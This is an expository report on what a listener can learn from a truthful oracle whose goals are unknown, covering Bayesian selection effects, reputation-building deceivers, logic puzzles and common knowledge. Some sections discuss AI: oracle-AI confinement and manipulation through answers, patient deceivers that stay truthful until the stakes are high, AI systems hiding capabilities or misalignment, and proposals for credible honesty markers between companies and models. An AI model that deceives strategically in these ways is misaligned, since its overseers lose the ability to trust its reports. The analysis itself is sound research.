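# Whether a truthful oracle's statements are evidence when its goals are unknown

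## What a truthful oracle is, and what counts as evidence

In this report, an oracle is a source that answers questions or volunteers statements and knows more than its listener. It may be a person, a machine or a hypothetical being. The oracle considered here never says anything false, but it may have aims of its own, and the listener doesn't know what they are. The question is how much she can learn from it.

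Suppose a traveller comes to a fork. The north road is short and crosses a river; the south road takes a day longer. An oracle that she knows never lies sits at the fork, and it tells her only that the bridge on the north road is sound. She can conclude that the bridge is sound, but she doesn't know why the oracle told her this rather than something else true, about the inns, the weather or the hills beyond the river. It may mention the bridge to everyone, or perhaps a landslide blocks the road two miles further on and the oracle wants her to walk into it.

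An honest oracle never asserts what it believes to be false, while a truthful oracle never asserts what is false. Ordinary speech blurs this distinction, but *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) draws it for machines. Philosophers of lying often use "truthful" to mean saying what one believes, but here it refers to whether the statements are true. A speaker with mistaken beliefs can be honest and still say something false, like a minister who sincerely reports weapons that do not exist. Such a speaker can also tell the truth while trying to lie. In a Sartre story retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tries to mislead his interrogators by making up a claim that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. For an oracle that makes no mistakes, honesty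 and truthfulness are equivalent.

A candid oracle volunteers what the listener would want to know, and neither property requires that. The standard that Evans and colleagues propose almost never obliges a system to divulge anything, and they point out that a system which makes no statements would meet it trivially. They borrow a distinction from logic between a system whose statements are all true and one that will state any truth when asked. Candour goes further than either, because a candid oracle offers information without being asked.

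Courts have had to deal with the gap between what a witness asserts and what a listener infers. A lawyer asked a witness named Bronston, who was under oath, whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. When asked whether he had ever had one, he replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. Both answers were true, but according to the record of the case on Justia, he had also held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. The government prosecuted him for perjury. In 1973 the US Supreme Court held unanimously that a literally true but evasive answer is not perjury, and, as the Justice Department's *Perjury Cases* explains, it left the questioner responsible for pressing for the whole truth. Anyone who concluded from the Zurich answer that Bronston had never had a Swiss account of his own inferred something he had not asserted.

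### The statement and the saying of it

The traveller at the fork has learned that the bridge is sound, which is the content of the statement, and that this oracle said so here and now, which is the utterance. Read the Sequences' *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* makes the same distinction: "The spoken sentence is not the fact itself."

An example from Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* shows the difference. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will die. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. The jailer never lies, and he will not tell a his own fate. Suppose a also knows that the jailer hates to name c and will do it only when he cannot truthfully name b. The jailer names c. The content of that statement alone rules out c being spared and leaves a and b equally likely to be spared. But if a were going to be spared, b and c would both die, and the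 jailer would have named b. So a can conclude that b will be spared and that he himself will die.

He could work this out because he knew the jailer's selection rule, the rule a speaker uses to decide which true thing to say, or whether to say anything. The technical literature often calls it a protocol. A listener updates naively if she ignores this rule and revises her beliefs as if she had learned only that the statement is true. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) calls this "naive conditioning" and attributes the error to the listener's initial list of possibilities, which includes the ways the world might be but not what the speaker would have said in each.

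### Bayes' rule

Probability theory has a standard recipe for learning from an event. Write H for a hypothesis, U for the utterance, and P(H | U) for the probability of H given U. Bayes' rule is then

P(H | U) = P(H) × P(U | H) / P(U)

In words: the probability of the hypothesis after the utterance equals its probability before, multiplied by how probable the hypothesis made the utterance, and divided by how probable the utterance was overall. It is often easier to work with odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false:

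P(H | U) / P(not-H | U) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(U | H) / P(U | not-H)]

The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the utterance is if the hypothesis H is true than if it is false. The utterance is evidence for H if the ratio is above 1, evidence against H if it is below 1, and no evidence either way if it equals 1.

A large likelihood ratio need not produce a high probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) discusses the probability that a randomly chosen American alive at the start of 2000 died during that year. Of those who died, 57 per cent were 75 or older, compared with about 5.6 per cent of those who survived. Learning that the person was 75 or older therefore multiplies the odds of death by about ten, but the probability rises only from 0.9 per cent to 8.2 per cent because it started so low.

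Now let the speaker be a truthful oracle, and write C for the content of what it said. A truthful oracle never says C when C is false, so P(U | not-C) is zero. Every way in which the utterance could have come about is a way in which C is true, and so

P(C | U) = 1

This reasoning does not depend on the oracle's motives. The bridge is sound whether the oracle is kind, malicious or bored. The listener can be equally certain of whatever follows logically from C, alone or together with things she already knows for sure. All of this requires her to be certain that the oracle is truthful.

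Any other hypothesis gets different treatment. Because the oracle can say C only when C is true, the likelihood ratio for H splits into two factors:

[P(C | H) / P(C | not-H)] × [P(U | C, H) / P(U | C, not-H)]

The first factor is the evidence in the content, which is how much more probable the fact is if H is true than if H is false. The second comes from the selection rule and is how much more likely the oracle would be to mention the fact, given that it holds, if H were true than if H were false. Naive updating uses only the first factor, which gives the right answer when the second equals 1.

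The essay on filtered evidence illustrates the second factor with a coin that favours either heads or tails, two to one, with both possibilities equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. The three heads on their own carry a content factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The rest of the arithmetic, for three possible selection rules, follows.

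| The speaker's selection rule | Content factor | Selection factor | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles on flips 4, 6 and 9 beforehand and reports how they land | 8 | 1 | 8 | 89% |
| Names three heads at random whenever there are at least three | 8 | about 0.18 | about 1.4 | 59% |
| Names every head there was | 8 | 1/128 | 1/16 | 6% |

Under the last rule, the listener can infer from the report that the other seven flips were tails. Under the middle rule, the listener learns very little, because even a coin that favours tails yields three or more heads in ten flips about 70 per cent of the time. The naive listener's answer is 89 per cent under all three rules.

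She is also easy to lead. The same essay describes a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not hold a diamond. By law, he must say only true things, but he can leave things out. If there are enough signs to choose from, he can make a naive listener believe anything he likes by choosing which true ones to report. But it is also a mistake to ignore everything an interested party says. A listener who already knows the strongest points on both sides has little reason to think the arguer is hiding something new, and the favourable sign he pointed to is still evidence that the box holds a diamond.

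Suppose the traveller at the fork gives even odds to H, the hypothesis that no landslide blocks the north road, and the oracle truthfully tells her that the bridge is sound. The bridge's condition has no bearing on landslides in the hills, so the content factor is 1, and the effect of this same true statement on the probability of H depends only on how the oracle selects what to say. If the oracle mentions the bridge to everyone whenever it is sound, she learns nothing about the hills and the probability stays at 50 per cent. If the oracle is candid, it would have warned her of a landslide, so she can be certain that there is none. If the oracle enjoys stranding people and mentions a sound bridge four times as often when a landslide blocks the road, the probability falls to 20 per cent.

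Grünwald and Halpern point out that even someone who knows she should reason about what the speaker would have said in each case may not know those probabilities, and sometimes could not have listed the possible statements beforehand. A listener who doesn't know an oracle's goals is in this position.

### What an oracle that cannot lie can still do

A truthful oracle cannot make false assertions, but it can still choose which truths to state, stay silent, or act on the world. It can do any of these for an instrumental aim, meaning an effect it wants its statement to have beyond informing the listener.

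*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) has an example that illustrates the first two. A recruiter has interviewed ten people for a job and found only one, Claire, who can do it. While negotiating her salary, he tells her that more than a hundred people applied and that he interviewed the ten with the strongest credentials. All of this is true, but Claire will probably think he has somebody else to hire. Rogers and colleagues call this paltering, the active use of true statements to give a false impression. If Claire instead remarked that he must have plenty of other good candidates and he didn't correct her, that would be strategic silence, the withholding of a true statement because saying it would not serve the speaker's aims. Silence also has a likelihood under each hypothesis, so a listener who knows that the speaker had something to say can draw conclusions from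 it. In the right conditions, those conclusions build on each other until listeners take silence to mean the worst, a process economists call unravelling.

An oracle that can act on the world changes the problem more deeply, because it can bring about the facts it reports. If it tells the traveller that the bridge will be down by nightfall, it may be predicting a flood, or it may be planning to destroy the bridge itself. The announcement alone can also change what happens. If the oracle says the south road will be empty tomorrow, people looking for a quiet road could fill it and make the forecast false. A truthful oracle therefore has to find a self-consistent forecast, one that is still correct after it has been announced and acted on.

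Writers on artificial intelligence use the word "oracle" more narrowly, for a confined system that only answers questions and cannot act in the world. GreaterWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Confinement does not entirely remove the third freedom, because people act on the system's answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers restricting such a system to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", but concedes that it could still manipulate people through the content of its answers.

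How the oracle uses these freedoms may depend on what it expects the listener to conclude from its words, and that expectation depends on what each knows about the other. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student may privately know that the teacher will be late, but this becomes common knowledge only when one of them says it aloud in front of the others.

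A listener facing a truthful oracle must therefore decide whether to believe a statement, what else to infer from it, and whether to act on it. The listener can believe the statement because the oracle is truthful. To infer anything more, the listener needs to know the rule the oracle uses to select its statements, or at least have some idea of it.

The third requires still more, starting with the stakes. Suppose running into a landslide would cost the traveller three days, while the south road takes one extra day. She should then go north only if the chance of a landslide is below one in three. A candid oracle's remark about the bridge brings the chance below that threshold, but the same remark from an oracle that mentions the bridge to everyone does not. The oracle may also have anticipated this calculation. If it knows her policy, meaning how she would respond to each thing it might say,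 it can pick the true sentence that sends her where it wants her to go. Her choice of policy therefore partly determines what oracles will tell her.

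## An oracle that says it always tells the truth

The traveller at the fork knew that the oracle never lies. Suppose instead that she doesn't know this, and the oracle tells her, "I never lie."

The logician Raymond Smullyan popularized a family of logic puzzles set on an island where knights say only true things and knaves say only false ones. Suppose a visitor asks an islander which he is. A knight truthfully says he is a knight, and a knave says the same because he has to answer falsely. The answer has a probability of 1 under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the visitor learns nothing about whether the islander is a knight or a knave.

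That calculation assumes that the visitor asked. If a speaker volunteers the claim, the ratio depends on how often each kind of speaker does so, and it can fall below 1. If swindlers assure people of their honesty three times as often as honest people do, an unprompted "I never lie" takes even odds of honesty down to 25 per cent. The words would favour honesty only if a liar found them harder to produce, but a liar can say "I never lie" without difficulty. *Giving and Receiving Advice* (Sobel 2013) mentions a standard economic example of a signal that might be harder for liars to send, in which workers may pay for education that doesn't make them more productive in order to convince an employer.

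Because a knave always lies, the visitor can get the truth from him by asking, "If I asked you whether the north road is clear, would you say yes?" If the road is clear, he would answer the plain question with a no, but he lies about that too, so he says yes. A knight also says yes. The trick fails with someone who lies only when it suits him, and such a person may tell the truth for years.

### What ten true statements add

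The traveller could ignore the declaration and look at the oracle's record. Say she starts with three possibilities in mind. She gives 50 per cent to an honest oracle, 40 per cent to a patient deceiver that tells the truth until the stakes are high, and 10 per cent to a careless liar that lies half the time at random. The oracle makes ten minor statements, and she checks them all and finds them true. An honest oracle produces this record with certainty, and so does a patient deceiver. A careless liar manages it once in 1,024 attempts. Bayes' rule then gives

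P(honest | ten true statements) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1/1024) ≈ 0.555

| True statements so far | Honest | Patient deceiver | Careless liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 52.6% | 42.1% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 55.4% | 44.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 44.4% | 0.01% |
| No limit | 55.6% | 44.4% | 0% |

Ten true statements have raised the probability that the oracle is honest from 50 per cent to about 56 per cent, and further ones cannot raise it above five in nine. They have nearly ruled out the careless liar, but the odds between the honest oracle and the patient deceiver remain five to four because both would have said the same things. An oracle could easily recite a billion correct sums before asking for her savings, and the odds would still be five to four.

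The record lets her expect an eleventh minor statement to be true with a probability above 99.9 per cent. But suppose the oracle's next statement is that no landslide blocks the north road, and the stakes are high enough for a patient deceiver to lie. She had put the chance of a landslide at one half, and she should go north only if it is now below one third. If a deceiver would call the road clear whatever its condition, the chance is 4/13, or 31 per cent, and she should go north. If a deceiver would always state the opposite of the truth, the chance is 4/9, or 44 per cent, and she should go south. Without the ten earlier statements, the two figures would have been 32 and 45 per cent.

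A record of true statements is much stronger evidence of honesty when the oracle had something to gain by lying. Suppose a patient deceiver would have had a one in four chance of lying on each of the ten occasions. The chance of it telling the truth all ten times would be only about 6 per cent, so the same ten true statements would raise the probability that the oracle is honest to 96 per cent. But the traveller can use this reasoning only if she knows what would have tempted the oracle to lie, and she doesn't know its aims.

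### Building credibility and spending it

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies this problem for a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. In his account, people can communicate reliability only through their actions. They become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and they sometimes benefit from exploiting that credibility. The information must be valuable because an enemy could recite correct sums without losing anything, but would lose something by sharing useful information.

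A deceiver weighs what a lie would gain now against what being believed would gain later. Suppose it faces five decisions, worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 to it, and nobody will believe it again after its first lie. If its listener is credulous, it does best to tell the truth four times and lie on the fifth. If the same stakes come in the opposite order, it should lie at once. A listener who understands this will discount the fifth statement, which makes waiting less attractive and gives the deceiver a reason to lie earlier, at least some of the time. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) describes models by Sobel and by Benabou and Laroque in which an adviser whose interests oppose the listener's sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. Because a bad adviser does not always wait to lie, each true statement is some evidence that the adviser is good.

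A series of small matters followed by a large one is a poor test of an oracle. Small matters do limit the listener's losses while she finds out whom she is dealing with, and in some models it is best to start with them. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, found that when the possible conflict of interest is large, the stakes should begin low and rise, and that a larger conflict makes them begin lower and grow faster. In their model, however, the listener has hidden motives and the adviser must decide whether to keep informing her. The rising stakes give a biased listener a reason to behave well in the early rounds, so she is exposed later. The adviser prefers this delay because he would rather keep communicating, even with a biased listener, than expose her at the start, but someone testing an oracle needs early occasions on which it would have gained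 by lying.

An adviser can also hide how much it knows. In a model by Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), a spy is known to be an adversary but may or may not have secret intelligence. A spy who has it waits before using it to appear ignorant, and the target starts to act more openly. An oracle that has never answered a question about the hills may have been creating the same false security without making any false statements.

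All of this assumes that the listener can recognise a lie once she has acted on it. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to insiders and market gurus whose private information is unreliable. Because even an honest guru is sometimes wrong, a dishonest one can pass off his lies as mistakes and manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding him out.

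A guru's honest mistakes make deliberate lies harder to detect. Suppose a guru receives private tips that are right 80 per cent of the time. An honest guru passes them on, while a manipulator reverses one in ten and so is right 74 per cent of the time. Over a hundred announcements, the honest guru averages 80 correct and the manipulator 74, but luck alone commonly shifts either count by about four in either direction. A listener who starts out thinking that the guru is equally likely to be honest or manipulative should still put the chance of honesty at about 43 per cent after one wrong announcement. But if an oracle is known to make no mistakes, a listener who catches it saying one false thing knows for certain that it isn't truthful. An oracle that wants to lie without being caught therefore has a reason to let people think it makes mistakes.

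Even an adviser who wants the best for her listener may not tell the truth if she is being judged by her record. Morris describes an investor whose adviser may secretly want to off-load surplus stock. A bad adviser always wants the investor to buy more. In the final round, a good adviser no longer needs to protect her reputation, so she reports what she knows. If her information is right nine times in ten, "buy" from an adviser with a 50 per cent reputation for being good raises the investor's confidence in the asset from 50 to 63 per cent, while a 90 per cent reputation raises it to 83. A good adviser therefore wants a high reputation so that her later advice will carry more weight. But in the earlier round, recommending the asset always lowers her reputation, even if the recommendation turns out to be right, because bad advisers recommend it more often. If she cares enough about the later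 round, she will advise against buying even when she believes the investor should buy, and at the extreme her advice carries no information. An honest oracle with the same incentive couldn't lie, but it could withhold truths that would make it look biased.

*A Reputation for Honesty* (2020) compares an honest type who never lies with an opportunist who can lie without penalty, and asks when a patient player can be sure of benefiting from a reputation for honesty. One sufficient condition is that the other players believe an honest player would make every possible announcement at least some of the time. If they think an honest player would never make a certain announcement, they will take anyone who makes it for an opportunist and give him no credit even if it is true.

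### Better evidence than a record

A fine can deter a lie if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the liar's gain. With a gain of 100 and a one-in-ten chance of detection, the fine has to exceed 1,000. But a listener who doesn't know an oracle's aims doesn't know how much it would gain by lying, and for some aims no fine she could impose would be large enough. She also needs somebody who can detect the lie and collect the fine.

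*Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) models a patient speaker who faces one listener after another and suffers a psychological penalty for lying, the size of which only he knows. As the highest penalty that listeners think possible approaches the benefit of lying, the most that any speaker can obtain approaches what he would get in a single encounter if he could commit beforehand to a rule for what to reveal. That rule would serve the speaker's purposes and needn't reveal everything, so a speaker whose scruples nearly outweigh the gain from lying can be credible and still withhold information.

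The effect of a penalty also depends on whether it punishes lying or deception. Eilat and Neeman (2023) distinguish the cost of lying from the cost of deceiving, since a lie that nobody believes deceives no one. If the penalty applies only to false statements, the oracle can still mislead with true ones. A penalty for deception covers that too, but whoever imposes it has to establish what the listener expected and would reasonably have concluded.

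Some claims need no trust, because the listener can check them. If an oracle gives her two factors of a very large number, she can multiply them, and its motives don't matter. This works only if checking is much easier than finding the answer and she checks before she acts. Accuracy on checkable claims is little evidence of accuracy on uncheckable ones if the oracle can tell which are which, because a patient deceiver will be accurate on the checkable ones. Random checks partly solve this problem. If she investigates one statement in ten, and the oracle can't predict which, a deceiver that lies twenty times has only about a 12 per cent chance of going undetected, but one that tells a single decisive lie has a 90 per cent chance.

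She could also inspect the speaker by auditing its accounts, finding out who pays it or, if it is a language model, testing whether what it asserts matches what it internally represents. Inspection could distinguish an honest oracle from a patient deceiver before the deceiver lies, which no record of minor statements can do. This assumes that she understands what she finds and that the oracle can't stage the evidence to mislead her. Another approach is to remove the motive to deceive. Benabou and Laroque suggest restricting insiders' trading where it is hard to verify what they say, which requires the regulator to know at least what the insider stands to gain.

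### Humans who want AI systems to believe them

An honest speaker can have trouble being believed, because a liar can say the same things. Some AI safety researchers expect humans to have this problem when they negotiate with advanced AI systems. For example, companies might want to pay a system to reveal that its goals differ from theirs, or to stop hiding what it can do. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that the system would have good reason to doubt such an offer, since humans control much of what it remembers and perceives and already test it in invented scenarios. If offered payment for evidence of its own misalignment, the system might suspect that the offer is another test and that it would never be paid.

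The essay makes three tentative proposals. Companies would not deceive AI systems about the kinds of deal they may one day want to offer sincerely. They would choose a string of text and always be honest when it is present. And they would compensate AI systems for harms that result from helping humans, particularly when someone had deceived those systems.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns this into a policy that a company could adopt. The company would promise not to lie intentionally to its AI systems, or otherwise deceive them, in any statement between two designated markers. Only a few administrators could use the markers, and software would strip them from everything that outside users type. The company would log each use, and a compliance officer would review the log and publish a report every quarter. The policy makes two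 exceptions. False statements may appear between the markers in the initial training text, and the company may use false statements between the markers to test some models after training those models not to expect the truth there.

The markers' value as evidence depends mainly on the filter. It is meant to make them very improbable in a false message but leave them available for a true one, so that seeing them has a high likelihood ratio. The words "this offer is genuine" alone lack this property. Redwood Research considered replacing the string with a cryptographic key, but knew of no scheme that a language model could verify within its own computation. The model would have to rely on outside tools, which somebody could tamper with.

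A company could still publish a policy that it meant to break. Forethought tries to make that harder by encouraging whistleblowers and by promising not to remove violations from the training text. Publication would also tell outsiders what the company had promised and create a public discussion that models could read. But the developer selects what a model reads, and Forethought concedes that a company could fake the whole paper trail. It thinks that advanced models might recognise the fakery or consider it unlikely.

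A promise of compensation could make an AI system willing to accept an offer it didn't fully believe, because it would expect the company to make good any loss. But the system would have to believe that promise, and Forethought's draft offers only a statement of intent to compensate, along with a commitment to save the models and relevant records so that the company could pay later.

Researchers learn how AI systems behave by putting them in strange, made-up situations, so a company that reserves some situations for honest dealing can no longer fake those. Forethought therefore limits its strictest promise to statements between the markers, and it says that the absence of markers is not a significant sign of deception.

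### Lying to a simulated listener

A dispute on online decision theory forums shows why a promise never to lie needs a stated scope. The dispute concerns Omega, a hypothetical being that predicts people's choices perfectly and never lies. In Newcomb's problem, Omega offers someone two boxes, a transparent one containing a thousand dollars and a closed one. She may take both or only the closed one. Omega tells her that it has already predicted her choice, and that it put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone.

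Suppose Omega makes its prediction about a person by simulating her in enough detail that the simulated person thinks and hears as she does. The simulated Omega tells this simulated person that Omega has already made its prediction. But Omega hasn't made it yet, because it is still running the simulation it will use to make it. So Omega, which never lies, seems to have told a falsehood to its only listener at the time.

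Some contributors replied that Omega need not simulate anyone. A programmer can see, without running it, that a long function will always return 42, and Omega might predict people in a similar way. Others doubted that this could work for a choice that draws on so much of a person's thinking, since a perfectly accurate model would have to reproduce that thinking. Another defence was that Omega is only rehearsing when it makes a statement in a simulation, just as someone who plans on Wednesday to say "today is Thursday" the next day is not lying on Wednesday. This fairly describes Omega's position, but if the simulated person is conscious, she has still heard and believed a false statement.

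Omega could avoid the falsehood by saying something true in both settings: "Either I am simulating you to learn your response, or this is real and I have already predicted it." But hearing this may change her decision. If she thinks she might be the simulation, her choice may cause the million dollars to be in the real box, which gives her a new reason to take only the closed box. If she expects the simulation to end once she has answered, she may care more about that than about the money.

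One contributor suggested that Omega promise only not to lie to *you* during the experiment. The simulated person hears that promise too, and it is false if "you" includes her. Omega could truthfully promise never to lie to anyone outside a simulation, but then the listener has to work out whether she is outside one. If each real meeting has one simulation, and she can't tell the two apart and gives them equal weight, the promise has only a 50 per cent chance of covering her.

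## A truthful visitor and the islanders: what common knowledge of honesty adds

When several people hear the same speaker, it can matter to each of them whether the others believe him. A well-known logic puzzle shows how.

Ana, Ben and Cleo are the only people on an island without mirrors. All three have blue eyes. Each can see the others' eyes but not their own, and they never discuss eye colour. Anyone who works out that their own eyes are blue must leave that night, and in the morning the others see who has gone. They all reason perfectly, and all these rules are common knowledge. One day a visitor tells the three of them together that at least one of them has blue eyes. His truthfulness is also common knowledge. Nobody leaves on the first two nights, and all three leave on the third.

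In another version of the puzzle, a father tells a group of children that at least one of them has a muddy forehead. The oldest related example van Ditmarsch (2026) could find for *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* is a French parlour game described in 1823. Two players secretly blacken their fingers with burnt cork and pinch the others' faces, and each victim laughs because he thinks everybody is laughing at someone else.

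### Night by night

Suppose only Cleo had blue eyes. She would see two people with brown eyes, realise that the visitor meant her, and leave on the first night.

Now suppose that only Ben and Cleo had blue eyes. Each would wait to see whether the other left on the first night. When neither did, each would realise that the other must also have seen somebody with blue eyes. Since each could see that Ana's eyes were brown, both would know their own were blue and leave on the second night.

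Ana can see that Ben and Cleo have blue eyes. If hers were brown, they would have left on the second night. They are still there on the third day, so hers must be blue. Ben and Cleo reason the same way.

Three people whose eyes are either blue or brown can have eight combinations of eye colour. An outsider who knew the rules but couldn't see anyone's face could rule out combinations as follows.

| Stage | Combinations left | Islanders with blue eyes |
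|---|---|---|
| Before the visitor speaks | 8 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
| After he speaks | 7 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| After nobody leaves on the first night | 4 | 2 or 3 |
| After nobody leaves on the second night | 1 | 3 |

A night when nobody leaves is informative because some combinations would have made somebody leave. The islanders can rely on this because under the rules nobody can hide what they know. The silence of someone who may choose to withhold a truth is harder to interpret.

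### What the visitor added

All three islanders could already see that somebody had blue eyes, but nobody would ever have left if the visitor hadn't said so. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves the same result for the muddy children puzzle. Without the visitor's remark, if only one islander had blue eyes, she would have no reason to think anyone did, so she would stay. Two blue-eyed islanders would therefore learn nothing when neither left on the first night, and three would learn nothing when nobody left on the second.

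Everyone knew beforehand that somebody had blue eyes, and everyone knew that everyone knew it. Ana, for instance, knew that Ben could see Cleo's blue eyes. But Ana thought her own eyes might be brown. If they were, Ben might think his were brown too, and then he couldn't rule out that Cleo saw nobody with blue eyes. So Ana didn't know that Ben knew that Cleo knew somebody had blue eyes. The visitor's public remark supplied this third level of knowledge and all the higher ones.

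Halpern and Moses show that when *k* children are muddy, the children start with *k* − 1 levels of this knowledge and need *k*. They also point out that the father would not help by taking each child aside and saying the same thing without the others noticing. Each child would have heard a true statement from a source they trusted, but still couldn't work out whether they were muddy.

### When the islanders doubt one another

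The visitor's remark can become common knowledge only if his truthfulness already is. *Brain Teaser* (2009) quotes a wording by the mathematician Terence Tao in which the visitor has won "the complete trust of the tribe", but this doesn't say whether each islander knows that the others trust him. *Blue Eyed Islanders. (A Logic Puzzle)* (2008) raises a similar objection about the islanders' logic and devotion to their customs. An early wording said that they all knew these things about each other, but not whether they all knew that they all knew them, and so on, so the deduction isn't guaranteed to work.

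In a version without Cleo, it is common knowledge that Ana believes the visitor. Ben believes him too, but Ana isn't sure that he does. Nobody leaves on the first night. Ben knows that Ana would have left if his eyes were brown, so he leaves on the second. Ana can't use the same argument. Ben may have stayed on the first night because her eyes are blue, or because they are brown and he didn't believe the visitor. Ana never learns her own eye colour. Ben's departure doesn't help her, because he would have learned his eye colour when she stayed even if he disbelieved the visitor.

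With Cleo back, and her trust in the visitor common knowledge like Ana's, all three still leave on the third night despite Ana's doubt about Ben. If Ana's eyes were brown, Ben would see only one blue-eyed person, Cleo. He knows that Cleo believes the visitor, so if she stayed on the first night, he could work out that his own eyes were blue, even if he didn't trust the visitor himself.

The doubt must be one level higher to stop all three. Suppose nobody knows at first whether the others believe the visitor. Before the first night, each pair talks in private, and each person learns that the other believes the visitor. Nobody knows whether the other two have had this conversation. Everyone now believes the visitor and knows that everyone else does too.

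Ana again supposes that her eyes are brown. Cleo would then be the only blue-eyed person Ben could see, and he would wait to see whether she left on the first night. When she stayed, he could conclude that his own eyes were blue only if he was sure that she believed the visitor. Ana knows that Cleo believes the visitor, but she doesn't know that Ben knows this, or that Cleo knows that Ben believes him. Knowing either would let Ana deduce that her eyes are blue. Without that knowledge, her deduction stops on the third day. Ben and Cleo may still be there because Ana's eyes are blue, or because hers are brown and each of them was unsure about the other. Ana therefore stays, and since Ben and Cleo are in the same position, nobody leaves on that night or any later one.

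Common knowledge can fail even if no one doubts the visitor's honesty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this can happen if some people think that others didn't hear the announcement, couldn't understand it or couldn't draw the necessary inferences.

### Many levels are still too few

Forty blue-eyed islanders would need forty levels of knowledge. Some tasks require infinitely many levels, at least for perfectly rational people. The standard example comes from *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989).

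In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, Lizzi and Joanna want to have dinner at whichever restaurant, A or B, their favourite chef is working in that day. He is at A with probability 0.51, and only Lizzi learns where he is. Meeting at the right restaurant is worth 2 to each of them, going to B alone is worth −4 because of the parking fee, and every other outcome is worth 0. If the chef is at B, Lizzi sends Joanna an email. Their computers automatically confirm every message they receive, including confirmations, but each message has a small chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

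If Joanna receives nothing, the chef is almost certainly at A, so she goes there. Suppose Lizzi has sent the first message and received no confirmation. Either her message or Joanna's reply got lost, and a lost message is slightly more likely because a reply can get lost only if the message arrived. So Joanna is more likely than not to go to A. Going to B would give Lizzi an expected payoff below −1, and going to A gives her 0, so she goes to A even though she knows the chef isn't there. If Joanna has received one message and heard nothing after her reply, she can reason the same way about Lizzi. The argument repeats for any finite number of messages, so they could exchange a thousand and still both go to the wrong restaurant.

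Few people would behave like this. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, cites experiments on close variants in which many people coordinate after a finite number of messages. He thinks they are behaving reasonably and the models are wrong to assume that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. If each thinks the other might go to B after a few messages, going to B can make sense. Rubinstein's result still shows that a long list of "she knows that I know" differs from common knowledge, but it poorly predicts what two friends would do.

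### Announcements as deletions

Public announcement logic treats a truthful announcement as the removal of every possibility that it rules out. Its models consist of possible states of the world, together with a record of which states each person considers possible from each state. A person believes something if it is true in all the states she considers possible. The central rule, as van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, gives it, is

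M, s ⊨ [!φ]ψ if and only if M, s ⊨ φ implies M|φ, s ⊨ ψ

Here M is the model, s is the actual state, and M|φ is what remains of the model after deleting every state in which φ is false. Under the rule, ψ holds after the announcement of φ if, whenever φ is true, ψ holds in the smaller model. If Ana can't tell whether a coin shows heads or tails, her model has two states. The true announcement "heads" deletes the tails state, so she then knows that the coin shows heads.

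The table of eye colours follows this rule. The visitor's announcement deletes the state in which everybody has brown eyes, and an uneventful night then works like a second announcement. *Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic* (2024), which uses a version with three muddy children, treats the children's failure to step forward as an announcement that none of them knows whether he or she is muddy. This deletes the states in which one of them would have known.

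These models don't include the speaker. Van Ditmarsch compares such announcements to the revelations of a benevolent god, which everyone accepts without question. A listener who deletes states in this way is updating naively. Naive updating is enough for the islanders, because their conclusion follows from what the visitor said, the rules and what they can see. They would leave on the third night even if the visitor had spoken because he wanted them gone.

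If it is common knowledge that the visitor might be lying, the state in which everybody has brown eyes stays in the model as a state in which he lied. A single blue-eyed islander couldn't be sure that her own eyes were blue, so she would stay on the island, and the islanders could learn nothing from the nights that followed.

Scepticism may also come from what a listener already believes. If Ana is convinced that the coin shows tails and somebody truthfully announces heads, the rule deletes the only state she considered possible. In the logic, she then believes everything, including contradictions, because no state remains in which anything could be false. Van Ditmarsch models two listeners who respond more sensibly. One rejects any announcement that contradicts her beliefs, so a truthful speaker cannot correct her mistakes. The other accepts the announcement and gives up the earlier beliefs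 that conflict with it, which lets a truthful speaker correct her.

### True until somebody believes it

Suppose a coin shows heads, Ana doesn't know this, and a truthful oracle tells her, "The coin is heads and you do not know it." Both halves are true when the oracle speaks. Ana believes the oracle and rules out tails, so she now knows the coin shows heads, and the second half is false. Only her knowledge has changed, whereas a forecast that a road will be empty could go wrong because people heard it and drove there.

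Van Ditmarsch and Kooi (2006), in *The secret of my success*, call this an unsuccessful update. They call a formula successful if it always becomes common knowledge when somebody announces it. The sentence about the coin cannot become common knowledge, however much the audience trusts the speaker. So a listener can be certain that what a truthful oracle said was true when it spoke, but she has to check whether hearing it has made it false. The islanders do this on the third day. The second uneventful night amounts to a true announcement that none of them knows the colour of their own eyes, and from that announcement they all learn the colour.

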